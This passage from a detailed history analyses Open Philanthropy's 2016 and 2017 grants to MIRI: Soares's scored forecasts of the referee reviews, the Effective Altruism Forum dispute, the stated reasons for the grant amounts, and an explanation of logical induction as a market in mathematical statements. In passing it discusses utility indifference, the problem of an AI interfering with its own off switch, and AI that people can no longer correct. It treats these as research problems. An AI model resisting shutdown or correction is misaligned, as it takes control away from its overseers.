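| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two, both unexcited; neither found an error |
| Online learning with unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two, both unfavourable; one found gaps in the proof |
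| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | One, very favourable |
| Kosoy's draft, "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | None |

He predicted the tone of the logical uncertainty reviews well. He expected most readers of *Inductive Coherence* to find it well written and correct, but to doubt that the mathematics was hard and to not quite understand the problem. He based this on earlier reviews from IJCAI, a large AI conference. He also expected people to complain that the online learning paper ignored obvious simplifications from its field, and they did.

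Soares was much too pessimistic about the reflection paper. He expected most reviewers not to understand it and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel, but its one external reviewer understood and admired it. Soares may have been imagining an ordinary computer scientist, whereas Open Philanthropy had looked for someone who knew this area of logic.

Soares also mispredicted the errors. He wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws in any of the papers, or if anyone called the online learning result incorrect, typos aside. If reviewers wrongly reported a flaw, he expected it to be in the reflection paper. The real gaps were in the online learning proof. The theorem still seems to hold, so Soares was right about the result, but his team had written up the proof less carefully than he thought.

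### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier rule is a standard way to score predictions like these. For each class, it takes the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the class that came true and 0 for the others. It then squares the differences and adds them up. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who knew nothing and gave each of the three classes a probability of one third would always score 0.67.

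The reviewers did not label their reports good, middling or bad, so the sorting here is one reader's judgement and not Open Philanthropy's or MIRI's. It gives:

- *Inductive Coherence*, middling: 0.20² + (0.60 − 1)² + 0.20² = 0.24
- Online learning, bad: (0.35 − 1)² + 0.57² + 0.08² = 0.75
- Reflection, good: 0.25² + 0.65² + (0.10 − 1)² = 1.30

The average is 0.76, slightly worse than a forecaster who knew nothing would score, but it depends heavily on how the papers are classified. If the online learning paper counts as middling, because the harsher critic of its proof thought someone could repair it, the average falls to 0.62. If *Inductive Coherence* counts as bad, because one of its reviewers thought the model was not very useful, the average rises to 1.03. More than half of the original total comes from the reflection paper, which had a single external reviewer. Three cases are far too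 few to show that Soares was a poor forecaster.

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, Soares wrote that the reviews mostly matched his predictions, which he had held with low confidence. His summary is fair for *Inductive Coherence*, but it leaves out the two surprises, one of which was in MIRI's favour.

He was more hopeful that the internal reviewers would see progress on MIRI's own agenda than that they would find that progress valuable for AI safety. He gave the reflection paper a 50% chance of a good verdict on progress and a 15% chance of one on value. The published reviews fit this pattern. According to the Open Philanthropy compilation, one internal reviewer called the paper "a meaningful step forward" on its problem but doubted that the problem would affect practical AI systems.

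### Yudkowsky's argument about simple results

Yudkowsky had warned Open Philanthropy before the reviews that impressive mathematics was the wrong thing to look for. In an email that Soares later published in part, Yudkowsky argued that progress in AI safety mostly means getting clearer about what the problems are. In his example, people start by joking that it might be dangerous to be the one holding an AI's off switch. They then realise that "utility indifference" is an open problem, because nobody knows how to design an AI that is indifferent to being switched off and so has no reason to interfere. After that, somebody might solve the problem for an idealised machine with unlimited computing power, and much later for real machines.

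Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, made a first proposal for utility indifference. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein saw that it completely failed, but Yudkowsky still considered it a lot of progress, because a graduate student who had seen it would know there was a problem to solve before building anything.

Yudkowsky expected the techniques that people eventually use in a safe AI to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who had not spent years struggling with the problem would think "I could have thought of that." He compared them to the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which rest on a simple idea even though Pearl proved many difficult things about them. When one of MIRI's own solutions looked hard, Yudkowsky took it as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around" in a subject it found confusing.

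Open Philanthropy summarised MIRI's advance comments as a prediction that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, a lukewarm review is very weak evidence against MIRI's work. For example, if reviewers were lukewarm about 80% of valuable work and 90% of worthless work, a donor who initially gave MIRI's work a 50% chance of being valuable should lower that only to 47% after a lukewarm review. An enthusiastic review, which would be twice as likely for valuable work as for worthless work, should raise it to 67%.

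With these made-up numbers, the praise for the reflection paper ought to help MIRI more than a lukewarm report hurts it. But Yudkowsky's argument makes that benefit hard for MIRI to claim. The external reviewer admired the paper partly because so few people could have written it, and Yudkowsky argues that this kind of difficulty doesn't make a result useful. The difficulty is still some evidence of the writers' ability, which Open Philanthropy also wanted to know about.

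Yudkowsky was right that referees can undervalue a simple idea, but useless results are often simple too. A referee's remark that a graduate student could have derived something in two days can be true of both a deep insight and a trivial exercise, so a donor needs some other way to tell them apart.

Yudkowsky wrote that most of the benefit comes from posing problems crisply enough for people to see that they are open. Referees can judge quite well whether a paper does this, and the logical uncertainty papers did badly by this standard. In Open Philanthropy's published reports, an external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* could not see why its conditions were the right ones, and the internal reviewer of the online learning paper was not entirely sure what obstacle to safe AI MIRI had in mind. The reflection paper did better. One internal reviewer liked its example of an operating system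 that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file, and thought it was a natural problem.

Other tests would have taken longer. Other researchers showed the value of Pearl's ideas by using them, and a donor could watch for the same thing with MIRI's. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it solved problems or failed to. In 2015 he had set MIRI the very ambitious benchmark of developing, by 2020, a version of Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, that is part of the world it reasons about. Repeatedly failing to solve such problems would count against MIRI, but a funder deciding in 2016 could not wait to see whether that happened.

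Soares made one prediction that Open Philanthropy could have tested more quickly, by giving the two logical uncertainty papers to one external reviewer. He predicted that Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist, or someone of similar calibre would probably get at least a little excited on seeing the papers together. In the excerpts he published, Soares did not propose this or any other test in answer to Beckstead's invitation. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative either, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers.

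### Which papers should have gone out

At the end of his predictions, Soares added as an "FYI" that he had been counting the two logical uncertainty papers as a single result. MIRI was interested in the conflict between their methods, but Open Philanthropy treated them as separate papers, and four of the five external reports it published were about them.

This probably made MIRI look worse than a review of the combined result would have. But the internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had read MIRI's blog post about the conflict and thought it was perhaps more interesting than the paper. The reviewer was still "not super optimistic" about it, but could imagine it leading to something more exciting.

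Soares had also listed "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein. In game theory, a player can learn to predict the others if its starting beliefs give at least some probability to the way they really behave, which is the "grain of truth". This is hard to arrange when the others are equally sophisticated and trying to predict the player too. The paper describes a large class of strategies for which it can be done. Soares put the chance of a good external verdict at 40% or more. His highest figure for the four papers that Open Philanthropy did send out was 25%, for Kosoy's draft.

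Soares later wrote that Open Philanthropy had left this paper out because it did not meet other criteria, which he did not name. One likely reason is that Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid Christiano's collaborations with MIRI, and the paper built on "reflective oracles", an idea that Fallenstein and Taylor had published with him in 2015. This would have been a sensible precaution, but the reviews then lacked the paper that MIRI thought most likely to impress. Donors did have another judgement of it, because the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading venue in the field, had accepted it that year.

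### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

The public argument took place in October 2016 on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post by Soares asking for donations. Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in the movement, asked about MIRI's academic publications and wrote that he had found Open Philanthropy's review fairly damning. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, answered that a non-profit outside academia should not recreate the pressure to publish. He added that MIRI had written only one of the papers it sent, the grain of truth paper, with academic publication in mind.

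Lewis thought the field should try a variety of approaches, so the claim that MIRI's agenda was unhelpful worried him less than the quality of its work. He found the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student somewhat harsh, given how Open Philanthropy had selected the papers. But academic endorsements and collaborations were also scarce, and MIRI now seemed to claim that even specialists could not appreciate its work without long conversations with its staff. He doubted this because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before.

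Soares conceded that the two logical uncertainty papers were technically unimpressive. He wrote that MIRI had finished the online learning proof in less than a week, which falls between the two external reviewers' estimates. He was impressed by an earlier step, in which Scott Garrabrant, the papers' main author, had worked out which two abilities AIXI lacked and noticed that the obvious methods for achieving them conflicted. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to turn such insights into theorems.

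One of the internal reviewers disputed a similar claim in another discussion on the forum. The reviewer cited two external reports in which referees asked whether MIRI's definitions suited the problem it started from, a question about the ideas rather than the difficulty of the proofs. The MIRI supporter who had made the claim conceded that this question was a significant part of the reviews. So the referees did examine the ideas within each paper.

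Lewis was not satisfied with Soares's answer. He thought sending unimpressive papers to a review of technical quality was a surprising error, and said he would have sent the best papers "by academic lights". He could hardly imagine a fairer hearing than one that included two former collaborators, outside experts and 100 hours of Dewey's time. He wrote that the simpler explanation was that MIRI was pursuing the wrong problems or not doing much good research. In his view, blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI sound "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

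Soares attributed the choice of papers to an honest miscommunication. By giving the online learning paper an 8% chance of a good verdict, he had meant to convey that these papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability. Open Philanthropy thought he meant only that the external reviews would be poor evidence, and gave the internal ones significant weight. His published email contains the low figures and the remark about a single result. But Beckstead had asked him directly which verdicts would be informative, and predicting that reviewers will dislike a paper is not the same as advising a funder to ignore them if they do.

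Soares also admitted two mistakes with Dewey. Dewey had asked questions such as which specific failure an advanced AI would show if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer them directly, when he should have said at once that MIRI mostly did not choose its research that way. He had also assumed that Dewey understood him, but midway through the process Dewey wrote up what he had learned so far, and Soares found many misunderstandings. He thought he should have asked Dewey much earlier to explain MIRI's ideas back to him.

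These admissions weaken Lewis's argument a little, because they give a specific reason why Dewey's 100 hours achieved less than they might have. They do not show that Dewey would have agreed with MIRI if he had understood it better. Soares said he was surprised by how much their views differed, since Dewey had a strong background in the subject. If MIRI could not explain its reasoning to him in that time, other donors had little hope of checking it themselves.

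Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy would not view MIRI's research more favourably in its next review. He lost after Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support with a much larger grant. Shulman, who could choose which charity received the $1,000, chose MIRI.

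## Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 after unfavourable reviews

Open Philanthropy had already made its decision when Lewis and Soares argued about the reviews. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates the $500,000 general support grant to August 2016.

Open Philanthropy explained the decision at some length on its website because it expected donors to want a frank assessment of a group that many people had found hard to judge. Staff who had not investigated the grant wrote the explanation, and MIRI's staff read it before publication. It mainly reflected the opinions of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky.

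### The two findings

Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations, and that the programme had limited potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research they would consider funding. They called the second conclusion particularly tentative, because some of the advisers thought versions of MIRI's research could be very valuable if pursued well. They were also not confident that they fully understood the research.

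It makes sense that they held the second conclusion less firmly. A computer scientist can compare a proof with others, but the value of the whole programme depended on what kind of AI people would eventually build. The advisers strongly agreed only that the programme was especially unlikely to help if, within 20 years, deep learning produced transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

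In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036, by any method, at 10% or more. If the chance was close to 10%, most of the probability lay in futures where the research might still matter. But a funder worried about AI has good reason to care most about the future that leaves the least time to prepare. Deep learning went on to produce the leading systems, so the advisers were right to single out the case where it leads to transformative AI early.

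If Open Philanthropy had thought better of the research, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. This would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. The decision-makers rejected that option, mainly because they had doubts about Agent Foundations, and then had to choose between a smaller grant and none.

### Reasons that depended on the research

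Open Philanthropy gave something partly because the assessment might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the subject for many years while few others did, and it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to judge the results. Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, and suggested that he might understand the problem better. That is possible, but people who find a line of research promising are also more likely to keep thinking about it.

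Doubt about an assessment is a reason to make a grant only if the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, since research that is hard to judge may also be worse than it looks. Open Philanthropy thought the possible gain was much larger, because few people worked on AI risk full time and traditional funders were unlikely to support MIRI.

Karnofsky had set out the general reasoning in an April 2016 post on what he called "hits-based giving". Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if a success would be large enough. In his example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. If bad reviews cut that chance to 5%, the risky grant would still prevent 250 deaths on average, half as many as the certain one. Applying this reasoning to MIRI requires estimating how likely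 a success is and how much it would be worth, but Open Philanthropy gave no figures for either when it explained the grant.

MIRI's research might also improve. MIRI had been doing research full time only since 2013, and most of its researchers were fairly new. It considered logical induction more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy could not say much about the result until someone had written it up. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second research agenda, on how to build safe systems with methods developed from the machine learning of the time. The advisers did not review this agenda thoroughly because MIRI had done very little work on it. Open Philanthropy thought it might come to rate the new work more highly than Agent Foundations, but worried that MIRI would have less to offer in a field where many other people were better trained.

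### Reasons that mostly did not

Open Philanthropy expected the grant to increase the number of technical people thinking carefully about AI safety. It did not think MIRI would generally draw such people away from the top AI laboratories, where it guessed they could do more good. It also valued MIRI's unusual outlook. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents much more likely than most researchers did, and was pessimistic about finding safety measures that would work in general. Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit from some people looking for ways the standard approaches could fail.

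This argument depends partly on the quality of the research, because an extra researcher is worth little if the work is poor. But the argument could hold even if Agent Foundations was the wrong programme, since someone who joined the field through MIRI might later do more useful work.

Other reasons for the grant concerned MIRI's past work. MIRI had been writing in depth since 2001 about the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an advanced AI goals that match what people value. Open Philanthropy believed that very few others were paying the problem much attention at the time. The advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI should receive some money in recognition of this. Such a grant is closer to a prize than an investment because it cannot cause work that is already finished, though it may encourage people to take up unpopular problems early.

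Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with helping other researchers and effective altruists whose work it liked. MIRI had given substantial early support to CFAR and to SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, both of which Open Philanthropy funded. In 2012 Karnofsky had complained that rationality training distracted SI from its goals, but CFAR, which had taken over that training, now counted in MIRI's favour. Open Philanthropy thought this history made it more likely that MIRI would do further good in unpredictable ways.

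Another reason for the grant was that MIRI shared the funder's values, particularly its interest in effective altruism. Karnofsky made this argument more generally in his account of how his views had changed, which Open Philanthropy published. He argued that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is give open-ended support to people who deeply share the philanthropist's goals. Shared values make a group less likely to spend unrestricted money on something the funder dislikes, but they are not evidence that the group can prove useful theorems.

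Open Philanthropy also had a practical reason to fund MIRI, which was one of the few groups that worked only on AI risk and could use more money at once. Karnofsky had announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would place a larger "bet" on this cause in 2016 than on any of its other causes.

Finally, Open Philanthropy wanted to pay MIRI for taking part in the review, as GiveWell did with charities. GiveWell (2017) described a $100,000 "participation grant" for charities that completed the first phase of its review and agreed to let it publish the interim results. They received the money whether or not GiveWell later recommended them. Good Ventures' *GiveWell — Top Charity “Participation” Grants* explains that charities were paid because they have to invest a lot of time in the process without knowing whether a recommendation will follow.

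Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had put several times as much staff time into its review as charities typically put into GiveWell's, and it expected to ask for substantially more. If "several" meant three and the payment rose in proportion, MIRI's time alone would have been worth $300,000, more than half of the grant. Open Philanthropy did not make this calculation, and said only that the argument would not justify the full amount. In March 2017 it paid much less for a similar purpose when it gave Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, a $25,000 planning grant to cover time he spent on its process for considering a larger grant.

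### The reservations

Open Philanthropy considered technical research MIRI's core work, but remained unconvinced of its value after a great deal of effort to understand the case for it. This was a major reservation because many of the reasons for giving concerned MIRI's other effects.

Open Philanthropy also had reservations about MIRI's communication, which it thought was often idiosyncratic and undiplomatic. It believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or reluctant to work on safety in case people associated them with MIRI. It added that some unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff, which it did not describe, had created similar risks, and it thought more harm of this kind was possible.

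If this was right, it weakens the argument that MIRI increased the supply of researchers. A group that brings ten people into a field and puts off ten others, some of them at leading universities, has not made the field larger. Open Philanthropy evidently thought the overall effect was positive, but it did not estimate how many people MIRI had brought in or put off.

Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and almost no hands-on experience of machine learning. The one exception it named was Jessica Taylor, a recent recruit. Open Philanthropy's intuition was that safety research works best when closely tied to the most advanced machine learning. MIRI was therefore weak in the area where Open Philanthropy most hoped it would improve.

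### How Open Philanthropy chose the amount

MIRI could have kept operating without the grant. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI spent about $2 million a year and had $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve. It expected to raise $1.6 million to $2 million in 2016 without Open Philanthropy's help, which would roughly cover its costs. Soares said he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. He would put any further money into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, for which MIRI wanted $5 million.

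The grant was about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget and, according to MIRI, the largest it had ever received. MIRI hoped that the grant, a $300,000 gift from the donor Blake Borgeson, and continued support from others would together help to double its research team. The grant's direct effect was probably smaller. By Open Philanthropy's figures, $1.5 million a year would have paid for four to six researchers, so $500,000 would pay for one or two.

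Open Philanthropy had difficulty settling on a figure. It thought someone could make a case for anything between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It felt that $500,000 was consistent with seeing substantial value in MIRI, but not enough to justify meeting all its needs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy added that it had kept the grant small partly because it had not made many grants in AI safety at the time, so a large one might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it meant to give.

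A grant can convey this kind of message only crudely. A funder could give $500,000 because it finds the research fairly good, or because it finds the research poor but values the organisation for other reasons. Open Philanthropy's position was close to the second, but a donor who saw only the amount could not have known that.

Open Philanthropy also thought $500,000 a year was similar to what it expected to recommend for "higher-end" academic researchers, though not those at the very top. It did not consider MIRI's research alone to be worth as much as theirs, and said MIRI's other contributions made up a good part of the value.

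Open Philanthropy's grants to academics make it possible to check this. In 2016 it also helped launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy later funded Liang's work at Stanford and a project by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley.

| Recipient | Total | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| Russell's centre | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1,111,110 |
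| Liang | $1,337,600 | 4 years | $334,400 |
| Levine and Dragan | $1,450,016 | 4 years | $362,504 |

MIRI received about one and a half times as much per year as Liang, and less than half as much as Russell's new centre. This fits the description fairly well, although the recipients were very different. Liang, Levine and Dragan each planned to spend about a fifth of their time on the work, with help from three or four graduate students. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had read Liang's proposal and recommended funding it, even though they disagreed with him and with each other about parts of it. Open Philanthropy also promised the academics funding for four or five years, but promised MIRI only one year, with a good chance of another.

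### The conditions for renewal

Open Philanthropy wrote that there was a "strong chance" it would renew the grant the following year. It thought most of its open questions would take longer than a year to answer, and that regular support would help MIRI plan.

Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two years. To win another renewal then, MIRI would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that Agent Foundations was relevant, impressive results in machine learning, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". Elsewhere in the same explanation, Open Philanthropy was stricter, writing that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable.

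Under the looser of these two tests, MIRI could keep its funding by helping to start another useful organisation, even if its research never improved. Open Philanthropy made a more precise prediction about Russell's centre. It recorded a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the technical advisers. Anyone with access to the centre's budget and the advisers could check that prediction in 2018.

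### Whether this was a reasonable way to decide

The referees' reports and Dewey's long investigation probably reduced MIRI's grant by about $1 million a year and lost it a two-year commitment. They had much less influence on whether MIRI received anything. The reports covered five recent results and had no bearing on what MIRI had written in 2001, whom it had helped since then, or how many hours its staff had spent answering questions. The advisers and decision-makers also agreed that MIRI deserved some recognition, so harsher reports might well have led to a smaller grant rather than none.

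Open Philanthropy had good reason not to treat the reviews as decisive. The referees had assessed only a handful of papers, while general support pays for an entire organisation. In his post on hits-based giving, Karnofsky had said that Open Philanthropy would not defer to experts, but would think it a bad sign if none of them agreed with it. MIRI met that modest standard, since one outside expert had admired the reflection paper and Christiano was relatively hopeful about the research. Open Philanthropy was also open about how weak the technical case was, publishing its reservations and most of the reviews of the finished papers.

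The main weakness is that readers cannot easily tell what would have led Open Philanthropy to give nothing. It listed many reasons without saying how much weight each carried, and several would have applied whatever the referees found. Some also depended on judgments about people it knew well. In the same post, Karnofsky conceded that it was sometimes difficult to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it, but he thought that refusing such grants would mean missing some of the best opportunities. He may have been right, but a list of unweighted reasons gives outsiders little protection against favouritism.

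The argument from uncertainty was also weaker for MIRI than for a group about to close. Karnofsky had long held that being unable to rule out a huge success was not enough reason to fund SI. By 2016 there was more evidence that MIRI might succeed, and the sum at risk was fairly modest. But MIRI could pay its existing researchers without the grant, so Open Philanthropy could have waited a year to see whether logical induction and the machine learning agenda were any good. The grant would mostly help MIRI hire a few more people, and the referees had found most of the recent recruits' work unimpressive.

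The grant is easier to defend as payment for MIRI's time and recognition of its early work, plus a small bet on its research. Open Philanthropy could have shown donors how much was for the research by splitting the $500,000 into separate amounts for each purpose.

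## The 2017 grant of $3.75 million and the review of logical induction

In September 2016, a month after the first grant, MIRI published *Logical Induction*, a paper of more than 120 pages by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors. Open Philanthropy had been unable to say much about the result before it was written up. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, largely because one outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed this work very favourably. Three months earlier, Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey had publicly explained why he doubted that MIRI's theoretical research would help much.

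### A market in mathematical statements

People often have to guess whether a mathematical claim is true long before anyone can prove it. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the post that announced logical induction, gives as examples a famous conjecture and the claim that a certain computer program has a bug. Logical induction expresses each guess as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.

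Every day a program sets new prices, while a slower process adds to a list of proved theorems. On day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The traders are also programs, and they compute what to buy and sell from the prices so far. They must be efficient, meaning that the time they take to compute their trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

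A trader's shares must be valued before anyone knows which statements are true, so Garrabrant and his co-authors consider every combination of true and false that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed a fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader can exploit it.

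The criterion relaxes a test of rational belief. Philosophers have long argued that a person's probabilities are irrational if a bookmaker could offer them a "Dutch book", a set of bets that they would accept and be certain to lose money on. This test is too strict for anyone with limited time to think, because the bookmaker only needs to know one theorem that the person does not. Logical induction requires only that the market's losses to any efficient bookmaker be limited.

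### The digits of pi again

Suppose that each day the market sells shares in the claim that a new, very distant digit of pi is a 7, and each share pays $1 if the claim is true. About one in ten of these digits is a 7, and no efficient program can tell which. If the price stays at 6 cents, a trader can buy one share, wait until someone has computed the digit, and then buy another. After 1,000 shares, it has spent $60 and collected about $100. It can repeat this forever, and it can limit its losses because it never holds more than one unsettled share.

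If the price stays at 15 cents, a trader can sell shares instead. After 1,000 digits, the trader has received $150 and paid out about $100. So the price has to approach 10 cents and stay there until the digit is known.

Traders also force the prices for different statements to be consistent with each other. If the prices for the ten possible values of one digit of pi add up to 95 cents, a trader can buy one share of each and be certain of receiving $1, making 5 cents without using any information about pi.

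MIRI had been trying to combine these two abilities since its earlier papers on logical uncertainty. In a market, one trader can correct the totals and another the frequencies, and neither has to predict everything. *Logical Induction* shows that any market meeting its criterion is also inductively coherent. Much like the online learning paper, it handles long runs of related outcomes by looking at predictions spaced far enough apart that the earlier answers have arrived. It no longer has to assume that a perfect forecaster is available, which one of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers had considered most of the problem.

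### What else the criterion guarantees

Most of the proofs work like the examples about pi. The authors suppose that a market lacks some desirable property and then describe a trader who could exploit the market.

For instance, the price of every statement must eventually settle. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If nobody can prove or disprove a statement, its price must settle strictly between $0 and $1. If the price instead fell towards $0, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total but would end up with an unlimited number of shares that might each be worth $1.

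A more surprising theorem concerns lists of true statements that a program can write out quickly but that take a very long time to prove. The price of the nth statement on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even if the proof will not arrive for another thousand years. "Logical Induction" compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

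The market can also handle statements about itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price is lower, the share is worth $1 and traders should buy, but if it is higher, the share is worthless and they should sell. The prices of such statements approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on.

Another theorem concerns a logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs. Roughly, if it assumes that it will one day give a statement a probability above 95%, its current probability for the statement, given that assumption, is at least 95%. Logical induction avoids the obstacle from Gödel that arose in the paper on self-reasoning, because it requires well-founded confidence instead of proof. But confidence that later probabilities will be accurate does not show that a successor will act safely.

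*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and shows that its algorithm has 12 of them. The algorithm was designed for only two, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that no efficient trader can exploit them, and the other ten followed. This is good evidence that the criterion is more than an arbitrary definition, and it answers an external reviewer's complaint that the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* seemed to have no clear justification.

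### The algorithm and its limits

*Logical Induction* gives an algorithm for finding good prices. The algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders and lets in one more each day. It scales down any trade that might take a trader's losses past a set budget. It then combines all the traders' orders as if they came from a single firm, giving less and less weight to later traders and larger budgets. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

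The algorithm then sets prices that leave the firm almost nothing to gain. Whatever turns out to be true, the firm can make at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3, and so on, so its total gain stays below $1 forever. Since the firm cannot exploit the market, no efficient trader can.

The difficulty is that the orders and the prices depend on each other. Garrabrant and his co-authors solved this by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a standard result in topology, extends this argument to many statements at once.

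The theorem shows that suitable prices exist, but the algorithm finds them by trying one list of prices after another. It checks each list against every way in which the traded statements could be true or false. With 50 statements, it has 2^50 combinations, or about a quadrillion, to check for each list. The authors called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The other limitation is that nobody can calculate how long the market takes to learn, even with a faster computer. If someone could calculate a deadline by which the price of any provable statement would have risen above a chosen level for good, they could find out whether any statement had a proof. They would search for a proof while checking whether the price was ever below a chosen level after the deadline for that level. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no program can determine, for every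 statement, whether it has a proof.

The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Someone could set every price to zero for the first billion days, and the market would still be a logical inductor if its prices were set properly afterwards. The same external reviewer had objected that *Inductive Coherence* guaranteed nothing at any stage people would reach. *Logical Induction* presents a much better theory, but that objection still applies.

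The authors replied to this kind of worry by comparing their algorithm with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a program could express and favours the simpler ones, but that no computer can carry out. They argued that its basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hoped that logical induction would similarly lead to practical methods, and would help engineers compare their approximations with an ideal whose behaviour they understood.

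### Reception and later work

Garrabrant, in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, traces the work to June 2013, when he was wondering how to combine different probabilities for the same event. People outside MIRI soon read the finished paper. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduced it to readers of the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, by asking for the digit of pi at position 10^100. MIRI (2016) reported in its October newsletter that the paper had also been discussed on Scott Aaronson's blog. This was mildly encouraging, because Soares had predicted that someone like Aaronson would be interested in the combined result, but discussing the paper on a blog is far from judging that the work would make AI safer.

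The full paper also appeared on 21 September 2016 in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive used by theoretical computer scientists. In July 2017, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a peer-reviewed conference. So by the time of the second grant, at least one outside specialist besides Open Philanthropy's anonymous reviewer had approved of the result.

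Later researchers have used the idea of a market to study decisions as well as beliefs. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) developed a theory of rational choice for agents that cannot work out every consequence of what they know, and applied it to games in which such agents try to predict each other. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) explains that their agent gives each decision to the trader who bids the most for it. It cites both this theory and logical induction as evidence that markets are a useful model of reasoning with limited resources.

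*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of its field and points out that the theory does more than bet on whether a proof will appear. If a market paid out only when someone found a proof, a statement and its negation would have a combined price of less than $1 if neither had a proof. Logical induction avoids this by valuing shares under every combination of true and false that is still possible. Ten years after the original paper, *Math for AI safety* (2026) presented logical induction to mathematicians as one way for an AI agent to estimate whether another agent will cooperate when it has no proof yet.

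So the theory has influenced research on idealised agents. The researchers who developed it had also hoped it would lead to practical methods, but this later work offers much less support for that.

### Dewey's doubts

Dewey published his essay about highly reliable agent design on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2017. He expected some of it to turn out to be wrong. Staff at Open Philanthropy and MIRI had disagreed with parts of a draft, and sometimes with each other.

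Dewey had found it hard to get precise reasons for the research from MIRI, so he gave the most convincing version of the case he could. In this version, advanced AI will greatly affect the world, and past a certain point people may be unable to correct it. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes. Even small mistakes could be catastrophic, so researchers should work out such an account first. Dewey thought this work resembled basic science, which has often produced important discoveries that nobody could have predicted.

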